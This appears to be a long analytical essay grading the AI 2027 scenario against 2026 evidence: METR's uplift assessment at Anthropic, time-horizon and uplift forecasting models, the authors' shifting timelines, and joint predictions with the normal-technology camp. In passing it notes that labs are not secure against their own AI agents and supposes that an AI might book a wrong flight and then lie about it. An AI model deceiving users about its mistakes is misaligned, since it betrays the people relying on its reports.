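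METR might not be able to confirm a 120-hour horizon even if a model had one. It warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough.

The result also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's set, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies than on METR's set. If the same ratios applied to 80% horizons, May's figure would be about 62 hours on the easily checked tasks and between one and one and a half hours on everyday company work. One more doubling would then meet the marker on the easily checked tasks. Everyday company work matters more to the scenario's plot, because an AI that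 takes over all the coding at a company must also do the tasks that are harder to check.

### METR inside Anthropic

The best evidence on uplift comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), conducted at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's researchers saw benchmark results for unreleased models, data on compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

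The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

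This 1.9 and the scenario's 1.9 measure different things. METR compared Anthropic's overall rate of progress with its earlier rate, whereas uplift in *AI 2027* compares the rate of algorithmic progress with what it would be without AI. The difference probably favours the scenario. If the overall rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has raised progress to 1.8 times its old rate. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the earlier progress came from growth in compute, which has continued at the same rate, and half from algorithms. Algorithms would then have to improve 2.6 times as fast as before to raise overall progress to 1.8 times its old rate (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.8).

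*AI 2027* responded within days, concluding that if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*). On this measure, 18 months would have covered about 23 months of the story, or about 1.3 times the scenario's pace. In February the same category had scored 0.17. Progress did speed up in between, but much of the increase must come from replacing a guess about uplift with a measurement of something related to it, so both scores are less reliable than their precision suggests.

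There are good reasons to doubt the estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's cautions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. METR gave almost no weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest model made them 12 times as productive.

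Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, but admitted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's earlier statements are evidence against the suspicion that it exaggerated its progress ahead of its share sale. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's staff also do not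 seem to have been looking for this result, since they had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The assessment goes further than Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which found no sustained doubling, but it doesn't show that the loop now sustains itself. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant and that AI working entirely alone contributes little so far, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

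### Coding, China and jobs

The scenario's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", is the most accurate of its three chapters on that year. In it, OpenBrain's carefully managed agents do best on clearly defined tasks. This nearly matches Redwood Research's finding that AI does well on tasks that are easy to check and much less well on typical company work, as well as METR's account of AI as an assistant at Anthropic.

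The chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", has so far been wrong about its main event, in which the Chinese government merges the country's leading AI projects and makes compute a top priority. The authors wrote in August that they would probably have heard if this had happened. Some of the background is closer to reality. The story places the best Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's. A comparison based on the Epoch Capabilities Index put the real gap at about four months, though the authors think the index may understate it. The story also gives China 12% of the world's AI compute, which they still consider a reasonable estimate.

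In the same chapter, OpenBrain's security is good enough to stop criminal hacking groups and rogue insiders. The authors don't think Anthropic or OpenAI has reached that level, because neither is secure against its own AI agents. They would rate both companies higher if the only question were whether someone could steal a model.

In the scenario, AI takes some jobs in late 2026. The market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs do well. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. This is close to the scenario, in which beginners struggle while the labour market otherwise functions. However, the 19% figure covers many occupations besides programming, and other causes may have contributed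 to the gap. The finding also doesn't help much in choosing between the two camps, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change particular jobs long before it transforms the economy.

### Can the authors mark their own work?

Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the predictions, the categories and the method of averaging, and their reputations depend on the result. In February, at least, they preferred a method that gave 65% when they could have reported 75% or 84%. They also published a spreadsheet with every prediction so that others could recalculate the grade.

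An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable. It found in autumn 2025 that nearly every prediction for August had come true by the end of September, only about a month late, though its author said these were the easiest predictions to verify. Second Thoughts was harsher, but it used the numbers from the authors' own scoring and disputed only which of them mattered. No independent reviewer seems to have graded all fifteen predictions from scratch. That would be worth doing, particularly for uplift, where the score depends most on the authors' own estimates.

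A more serious objection, which applies no matter who does the grading, came from a reader of Second Thoughts, who argued that *AI 2027* is really two stories. In the first, AI improves steadily until early 2027. In the second, it suddenly takes over most office work, and accurate predictions in the first story are weak evidence for the second. This is a fair criticism of the pace multiplier, which assumes that the real world is following the scenario's path at a different speed. If AI stalls when it can do most coding but can't decide which research is worth doing, we couldn't use a pace of 65% or 90% up to that point to predict when the takeoff begins.

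Lifland thinks the evidence before the takeoff will differ depending on which view is right, though people will have to look carefully for it. Uplift is the best candidate for such evidence because it connects the first story to the second. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and says it is not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic also removed much of the analysis behind that conclusion.

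## How far have the AI 2027 authors moved their dates, and why?

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the kind of evidence that the AI Futures Project had said would change its views. When it graded its *AI 2027* scenario in February 2026, the group named four things to follow during the year: uplift studies, company revenues and valuations, coding time horizons, and harder benchmarks. *AI 2027* had given figures for the first three but mostly not for the last, because the benchmarks the group now cares about did not exist when it wrote the scenario. The group also warned that even at the end of 2026 it would probably be hard to be highly confident either way about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

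Kokotajlo had been more explicit six weeks earlier. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new forecasting model and included his list of what would change his dates. He would expect AGI sooner if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it no more than doubled. He would also move his dates earlier if benchmark trends kept their pace, because he thought they were more likely than not to slow within a year or two. He might rebuild the model around uplift measurements if a reliable series of them became available.

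The deadline for Kokotajlo's revenue test is near. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from about $20 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $70 billion in September, 3.5 times as much. Unless growth has stopped since, that points to shorter timelines by Kokotajlo's rule.

### Conditions for moving, but none for giving up

Each of these conditions would shift a date by some unstated amount, but none is an observation that would make Kokotajlo, Lifland or Larsen abandon the short-timeline view. Their commitments are vaguer than Narayanan's on that question, because he described particular events, such as a reliable wedding-planning agent, that would count heavily against his thesis. They are more precise than he is about small changes of mind, since he gave no growth rates.

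Part of the reason is that a forecaster who spreads belief over decades has to revise it very little after any one quiet year. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave about 9% to things "going crazy" by the end of 2026, and about 6% to there being no AGI even in 2050. If 2026 ends quietly, he has to spread the 9% over the remaining possibilities, which raises the 6% to about 6.6% (0.06 ÷ 0.91).

A reader asked whether the data from 2026 should make the authors less uncertain. The AI Futures Project answered that it should on average. But if timelines came to look longer, the authors might become less confident, because their probability would then spread over many more years. This is mathematically reasonable, though it also means that evidence for longer timelines would first make their forecasts less precise, and only much later lead them to admit error.

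Takeoff speed is the part of the AI 2027 forecast least exposed to evidence. Kokotajlo did not expect to learn much about it within a year, and thought that arguments over how to model it mattered more for now. But Narayanan and Kapoor reject a fast takeoff more firmly than any other part of the forecast.

### The medians, one milestone at a time

Much of the confusion about these forecasts comes from comparing dates for different milestones. The group's original coding milestone was the superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a company whose programmers all match its best one, work 30 times as fast and have 30 copies each. The automated coder is an easier milestone to reach. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Human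 engineers might still be somewhat useful at that point.

The group defines AGI as AI that matches or beats leading specialists in nearly every kind of mental work, which is close to the definition of strong AGI in the two sides' joint statement. The table lists each milestone separately.

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
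| AGI | July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | – |
| AGI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | – |
| AGI | August 2026 | Before about March 2029 | Little changed | – |
| Automated coder | Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
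| Automated coder | August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | – |

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives both of Larsen's figures. The AGI dates for April 2026 were calculated using the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced that month. Kokotajlo's date for August is inferred from a reader's remark that his median was less than two and a half years away, which the authors did not dispute.

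The dates moved later throughout 2025 and earlier in 2026. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's date was within about a year of the one he held when *AI 2027* appeared, while Lifland's was still roughly two years later than his original one. The AI Futures Project had published no further timelines update by 24 November.

### From a time horizon to a date

Until August 2026 the model's starting point was METR's time horizons. The forecaster takes the current horizon, guesses what horizon an automated coder would need, and counts the doublings between them:

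months to go = log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon) × months per doubling

METR's highest 80% horizon in May 2026 was 3.1 hours. If an automated coder needs a horizon of three working years, at 2,000 hours per year, the horizon must reach 6,000 hours. That is about 1,900 times the current horizon, or 10.9 doublings. At four months per doubling, this would take 44 months, until January 2030.

If one year is enough, the requirement falls to 2,000 hours, the number of doublings to 9.3 and the wait to 37 months, which ends in June 2029. Changing this assumption makes the date more than half a year earlier, with no new measurements.

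In April, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, saying he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. This is partly reasonable, because if a model with a horizon of hours already does a large part of a programmer's job, the whole job may not require a horizon of several years. But how impressive a model seems is a matter of judgement, and another forecaster could have used the same model without changing the requirement.

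The full model tries to include three things that the straight extrapolation leaves out. Growth in computing power and staff may slow, so each doubling of the time horizon would take longer. AI that speeds up research would shorten the doubling time. Each doubling may also be easier than the last, even without AI's help with the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland favour this last idea because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches.

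The effect is large. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 9.3 doublings then take 25 months instead of 37 and end in June 2028. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% more time than the one before, the 9.3 doublings take 57 months and end in early 2031. In the faster case, cutting the requirement from three years to one saves only about two months, because the last doublings are the quickest.

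Kokotajlo ran his own version of this test in December. When he assumed a steady exponential and left his other assumptions unchanged, he got 2034 for the automated coder, five years later than with the accelerating curve he preferred. When he also used the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, the steady exponential gave 2030. A good part of his early date therefore depended on the accelerating curve, which he preferred on theoretical grounds.

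Kokotajlo also saw two problems with METR's horizon estimates, though he thought neither made much difference in practice. The people whose times METR used as its human baseline varied in skill, and the more skilled ones tended to do the longer tasks. The way METR fits its curve also means that a model can improve at some tasks and be given a shorter horizon. He worried more that METR would have mostly stopped measuring horizons by 2027, because long tasks are so expensive to build, and that nobody could then tell whether the trend was steady or about to rise sharply.

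### An outsider rebuilds the model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, is the most useful outside critique. Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and objected most to its sensitivity to one of them, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing that parameter could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Although METR measures time horizons, Kwa thought they were too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter precisely.

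His replacement has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. It tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, written *f*, and assumes that people's work on the remaining tasks is always the bottleneck:

speed-up of research labour = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Labour becomes twice as productive if AI can do half the tasks, and a hundred times as productive if it can do 99% of them. Kwa assumed that this share, *f*, was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and rose along an S-shaped curve as models improved. He also made some deliberately cautious assumptions, including that AI never does quite all of the work and that progress in horizons never accelerates on its own.

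The median run of Kwa's cautious model passes 99% in 2032. That milestone covers all AI research, not just coding, so the date can't be compared directly with forecasts for the automated coder. Still, the model did not push the date back by decades. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

His critique therefore undermines the precision of the group's dates much more than their general view. Kwa's model is not strong confirmation of that view either, because he spent only about 15 hours on it and called his inputs educated guesses. He also noted that nobody can really test it against the past, since AI did very little AI research before 2025. Someone who thinks the last few per cent of research tasks are far harder than the rest, as Narayanan and Kapoor probably would, could reject the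 S-curve and therefore the date.

### Five years later, mostly without new evidence

The largest revision was to the model itself. With Lifland's median settings, its date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the version published alongside *AI 2027* to December 2031 in the December 2025 version. Kokotajlo and colleagues broke the five years down roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
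|---|---|
| Smaller effect from AI that helps with research before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Updated settings, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of this, or an eighth, came from seeing 80% horizons grow more slowly than expected. The authors acknowledge that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

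Some of the modelling improvements corrected mistakes. The authors hadn't noticed that their old model assumed research doesn't get harder as the easy ideas run out, so an AI that doubled the speed of research would have doubled the rate of progress permanently. The old model also exaggerated how much AI would help along the way, and half of the excess came from a bug.

Lifland had partly allowed for errors in the horizon-based model. In April 2025 it gave late 2028 for the superhuman coder on one of its settings, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain errors he had not found, which it did. He still adjusts the model's dates by hand. In January 2026 he put the automated coder about a year and a half later than the new model did. He put AGI about a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out AI that improves chip design or automates the wider economy.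 Each adjustment was as big as the whole revision of AGI dates that followed in April 2026.

The new model also made takeoff slower. In the old one, each doubling of AI R&D uplift took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new one's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if AI improved only in research taste, meaning its judgement about which experiments to run. If the first doubling takes four months, five doublings take 11 months under the old assumption and 30 months under the new one. In practice, growth in computing power would shorten the 30 months, and doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations. But the fast takeoff in *AI 2027* relied on doublings getting faster, and its authors now think it less likely than not that improvements in research taste alone would cause this.

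### What brought the dates forward in 2026

The April revision had more to do with evidence, though less than it first appears. The group added newly measured models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They also pointed to Claude Code, which reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release, and gave a little weight to the fact that AI company researchers continued to predict early automation.

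However, METR had also changed its test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days (4.3 months) on the new set of tasks and 165 days (5.4 months) on the old one. That difference is equal to most of the change that Kokotajlo and Lifland made. Both figures come from largely the same models. Kokotajlo and Lifland were right to use better measurements of old models as evidence, but those measurements are not a sign that AI progress had sped up since December. The support for their claim that coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months has to come from the new models and the revenue.

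The simple formula gives a rough estimate of how much each change moved Kokotajlo's forecast. Starting from 3.1 hours, the old doubling time and requirement give 60 months, and the new ones give 37. The lower requirement accounts for six months of that 23-month reduction if the doubling time is changed first, and nearly nine if the requirement is changed first. So roughly a third of the shift came from redefining the requirement for an automated coder. The share would probably be smaller in the full model, where later doublings go faster.

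In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* introduced a new method and conceded two of the main complaints about horizons: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree widely about how sharply the trend should curve. The authors now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift. They subtract one from the uplift, so that zero means no help from AI, and assume that the result doubles at a steady rate.

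Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The date would be May 2029 if present uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range METR measured among developers, and September 2027 if it were 4, as Anthropic's staff reported. So whether AI makes programmers 20% or 300% faster changes the date by less than two years, whereas the curve of the horizon trend can change it by two decades. The new method is therefore less fragile, provided that uplift keeps doubling.

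A reader pointed out that the simple formula assumes a 20-fold speed-up and the ability to work without people arrive together. If every project needs one decision that only a person can make, AI might multiply programmers' output by 20, yet a company that laid off its engineers would come to a halt. The objection is a good one because an automated coder is defined by what AI can do alone.

The authors also used a third method, extrapolating revenue, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. This is less impressive than agreement among three separate forecasters, because all three methods feed into the same model of research progress and the same people chose the inputs. They admit that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift figures. Kokotajlo then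 moved his date one month earlier because the scenario's 75% pace pointed to mid-2027.

Brendan Halstead, the third author, published his own forecast for the first time. He thought the model was too confident and gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, compared with the model's 70% and nearly 90%.

Until August, the authors had not settled whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Their dates now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. That is a sensible thing to forecast, but it is harder to grade, because the forecast will not have failed if governments or companies hold AI back and the automated coder doesn't arrive in 2028. The same group is campaigning for such a slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its *AI 2040*, published in July, as a proposal to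 delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and forcing more transparency from AI companies. The year 2040 is a policy goal, not the group's new median forecast.

### A story set earlier than its authors expected

Critics complain, correctly, that a scenario titled *AI 2027* was faster than most of its authors thought likely. At publication, Lifland and Larsen both had a median of 2031 for AGI, four years later than the title suggests.

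In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained why the scenario kept its takeoff in 2027. The team began the first draft in early 2024, when 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. His median moved later while they were writing, but so many details depended on the dates that changing the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. Almost everyone on the team also still saw 2027 as the most likely single year, or close to it.

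The explanation is candid, and a story has to be set in some year. But it means the authors kept the date partly because changing it was inconvenient. The most likely year is also a weak choice for a title, since it may still be improbable.

In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reprinted from the Guardian, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they had never been confident of 2027. They accused several newspapers of comparing the old most likely year with a new median, which makes any delay look bigger. They also said the newspapers had presented a website's default forecast as Kokotajlo's when it used Lifland's settings.

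The authors are right about the size of the change. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved by about two and a half years. But the newspapers did report the direction correctly, and the authors concede that they had not displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. They have since added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were later than the story's dates, so the scenario's grade has to be read differently for their forecasts. The story's AI outperforms people at everything about 33 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 was 39 months away, which implies about 85% of the story's pace. Lifland's median of mid-2031 was 75 months away, which implies 44%. These figures assume a constant pace, which none of the authors believes in, but they suggest that the first grade of 65% was slower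 than Kokotajlo's forecast and slightly faster than Lifland's. Lifland nevertheless moved his median later by four years during 2025. He attributes that mainly to corrections to the old model, METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down, and early results from the new model.

### Do forecasts that keep moving tell anyone anything?

The AI 2027 authors argue, in effect, that good forecasts should move in both directions, even though moving dates two years later and then one and a half years earlier can look like noise. If a forecaster's revisions always went the same way, anyone could predict the next one, and the forecaster should already have made it.

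By that standard Kokotajlo's record is mixed. Between February 2025 and January 2026 he moved his date for AGI later four times in a row, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly. When he published his forecast in December 2025, he wrote that he had private information favouring shorter timelines and expected his next update to go that way. He left his median unchanged, then moved it earlier in April. Strictly, the rule applies to probabilities and not to medians, but a forecaster who can predict the direction of his next update should already have made part of it.

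Lifland and colleagues list past revisions back to 2018, and the stated reasons vary in quality. In 2022 Lifland moved his median from 2060 to 2050 in response to evidence that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. He moved it to 2038 by January 2024 and to 2035 later that year, and says he no longer remembers exactly why he made either change. He thinks the second came at least partly from spending time with people who had shorter timelines. Kokotajlo first gave the end of 2029 as his median after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a fellow AI forecaster. Learning from well-informed colleagues can improve a forecast, but the forecasts in a group become less independent when its members keep adjusting towards one another.

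The revisions look small beside the authors' stated uncertainty. In December 2025 Lifland thought there was a 10% chance of an automated coder by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after 2085. That range is nearly sixty years wide, so moving the central estimate by two years does not discredit the forecast. The central estimate is also a poor guide to any particular year. The authors still treat full automation of coding within a few years as a serious possibility, and no revision since April 2025 has come close to withdrawing that.

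It would be more damaging if the forecast date stayed the same distance away as time passed. In December 2022 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, about four and a half years away. Three years later, in January 2026, it was almost five years away. The 2026 revisions broke this pattern, at least for now. By August the median was less than two and a half years away, and it had moved later by less than two years over nearly four years.

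Some of his older forecasts can soon be checked. In February 2024 he wrote that the chance of AGI would reach about 50% within roughly three years, or by around February 2027. If that month passes without AGI, the result will count against him by about two to one relative to someone who had thought AGI nearly impossible by then. That is a modest penalty for one forecast, but second and third misses would add up if he has not moved the date again by then.

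Readers of the August update noticed that Kokotajlo and Lifland, who share a model and most of their evidence, were still about as far apart as before, even though Kokotajlo's date was approaching. One reader asked which milestones would settle the difference. The authors discussed how best to measure the gap, and one of them called its persistence "somewhat concerning", but they did not name a milestone.

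## What did the two sides predict together, and what tests have followed?

Kokotajlo and Lifland have never named an event that would settle whose dates are better. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University hosted a workshop to find events that would test the much wider disagreement between the *AI 2027* authors and the normal-technology authors. Thomas Larsen attended from the *AI 2027* side and Kapoor from the normal-technology side, along with Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. The participants spent two days looking for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

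Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two sides had in common, based on conversations at the workshop and elsewhere. Larsen, Lifland, Kokotajlo, Kapoor and Narayanan rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views, and Asterisk published it in November 2025. About half of its eleven points of agreement concern safety and policy, such as not giving AI autonomous control of critical systems and preventing any company from going through an intelligence explosion in secret. The rest are mostly predictions, and outsiders can check at least five of them.

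| Joint prediction | Period | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may saturate every capability benchmark in the reports on GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 | By 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI may still fail to book a flight reliably | To the end of 2029 | Consistent so far |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive | Before 2029 | Consistent so far |
| AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Early 2029 | In doubt, at least in mathematics |
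| AI will not be able to work alone for long periods | Until strong AGI arrives | Wrong if taken literally |

### How much does "probably" commit anyone to?

The joint predictions are weakly worded. Under a heading that says most benchmarks "will likely saturate soon", the five authors say only that they believe this is "possible" by 2027 or 2028. They also say that none of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't book flights reliably at the end of 2029, which would not be contradicted if AI booked every flight perfectly in 2028.

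The forecast for strong AGI is firmer, but "probably not" covers a wide range of beliefs. The *AI 2027* team wrote that they agreed "only barely", while Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect strong AGI any time soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one side gives strong AGI a 45% chance of arriving before 2029 and the other gives it 2%. Both sides would agree that it probably won't arrive by then. An observer who started out thinking the two sides equally likely to be right would favour the first by more than 22 to 1 if strong AGI arrived, but would still give that side about a 36% chance of being right if it didn't. The workshop was looking for questions on which the sides expected different outcomes, and it might have found more if it had asked for probabilities.

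Kokotajlo has also changed his forecast since he signed. By August 2026 his median date for AGI was about March 2029 or earlier, which implies close to even odds of an event he had called improbable nine months before.

The two sides disagree more clearly in a footnote about booking flights. They compare AI with a travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient departure but won't book a flight to London instead of Paris. Both sides think AI might make that sort of mistake in 2029 and then lie about it. The *AI 2027* authors expect developers to fix such flaws "plausibly within five years, probably within 10", while Narayanan and Kapoor think it will likely take much longer, so 2035 would be a better test date than 2029. Both sides are right so far, since the assistants of autumn 2026 can find flights but nobody has shown that they are reliable.

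The prediction about autonomy already looked doubtful by early 2026. The two sides had written that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and wouldn't be able to operate autonomously for long periods. In January, hundreds of agents at the software company Cursor spent a week building a web browser without interruption. In February, Carlini had Claude build a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes both projects and notes that users found basic faults in each. The two sides could reasonably answer that they meant useful, dependable work, but they didn't say so, and both seem to have underestimated how long agents would keep going.

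### If strong AGI comes within a decade

In the statement's most important sentence, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if strong AGI is developed and deployed in the next decade, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". They concede this because strong AGI, by definition, would learn new tasks at least as well as top humans do, and more cheaply. When earlier machines took over some tasks, people could move to others, but strong AGI would leave them with no obvious tasks to move to.

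This is a much better commitment than most of those Narayanan made in conversation with Cotra. It has a deadline, around November 2035, and the *AI 2027* authors expect the opposite, since they think strong AGI is more likely than not within the decade. It also puts the whole thesis at risk. Its main defect is that we may not know the result for nine more years.

The terms also leave some room for argument. If an AI company built strong AGI and used it only for its own research, people would dispute whether it had been "deployed". Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. They don't think a company can create it in a laboratory by making language models bigger, because the system would have to learn through deployment.

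They say their framework might remain helpful if strong AGI arrives by a "more gradual route", although they think the end of that route is too distant to foresee or plan for. It isn't clear what they would say if AI got there in 2034 after eight years of slow learning in hospitals and law firms, since that would fit the route they describe but happen by a date they have ruled out. The fairest reading is that their thesis would still fail, because they concede that strong AGI within the decade would prove them wrong and make no exception for how it was built. The concession would mean little if a gradual route could save the thesis within that period.

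The *AI 2027* authors signed the claim that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. But they have a smaller reservation, given in a footnote, that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, especially if it matches top humans at many jobs long before it matches them at nearly all.

### Benchmarks on the way to saturation

The five authors call a benchmark saturated when AI matches or exceeds expert humans on all of its tasks. They say the ARC-AGI puzzle tests ("v1, v2, or even v3") might be saturated by 2028. Scores have risen fastest on the third version, a set of interactive environments that are all solvable by humans. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported two September scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

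The gap comes from the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. The lower score used the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing companies. The higher score used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. The joint statement requires a single system that nobody has tuned task by task, so the choice of score depends on whether OpenAI's features help with long tasks in general. If they do, 99.9% is a fair score and the benchmark is saturated. If they mainly suit this test, 62.7% is the better guide and the benchmark is not yet saturated. Either way, two years remain in the period named in the statement.

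AI has made more progress on older tests. The first version of ARC-AGI is nearly saturated, with verified scores of about 98%. In April, Kapoor and colleagues still listed Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, among the benchmarks that AI had not saturated.

SWE-bench Verified shows why the last few points on a benchmark can be meaningless. OpenAI's audit found that faulty tests rejected correct solutions to about 82 of the 500 problems, and that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and in September the research group Epoch AI rated it "Flawed". An expert programmer who solved every problem correctly but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%. By the joint definition, an AI that reached 84% without relying on remembered answers would therefore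 have saturated the benchmark, and a score of 95% might only mean that it had remembered which answers the tests accept.

The tests can also be too lenient. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the software's maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in the joint statement that they expected AI to saturate the benchmarks without being able to replace software engineers, and that people would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years. The *AI 2027* authors agree that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but think it is smaller. They regard some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in AI, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating research. High scores can't settle the disagreement, because both sides predicted them.

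### Who made the discovery?

Of the five authors' joint predictions, the one about science is the most likely to prove wrong. They wrote that in early 2029 AI would not be able to "independently discover new science". When they wrote this, the best systems were already improving rapidly at mathematics, the field where answers are easiest to check.

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of hard mathematical problems. In July 2025 the best AI solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the 43 problems in the corrected set (97.6%), and then solved the only one that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated. This is a remarkable change in fourteen months, but a benchmark problem's author already knows the answer, so solving the problem doesn't add to mathematics.

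On 6 October OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), which may bear on the two sides' joint predictions. It presents 722 manuscripts by a model that the company has not released. They include a result about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function cannot lie, and a proof that the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, holds for a special class of objects called CM abelian varieties.

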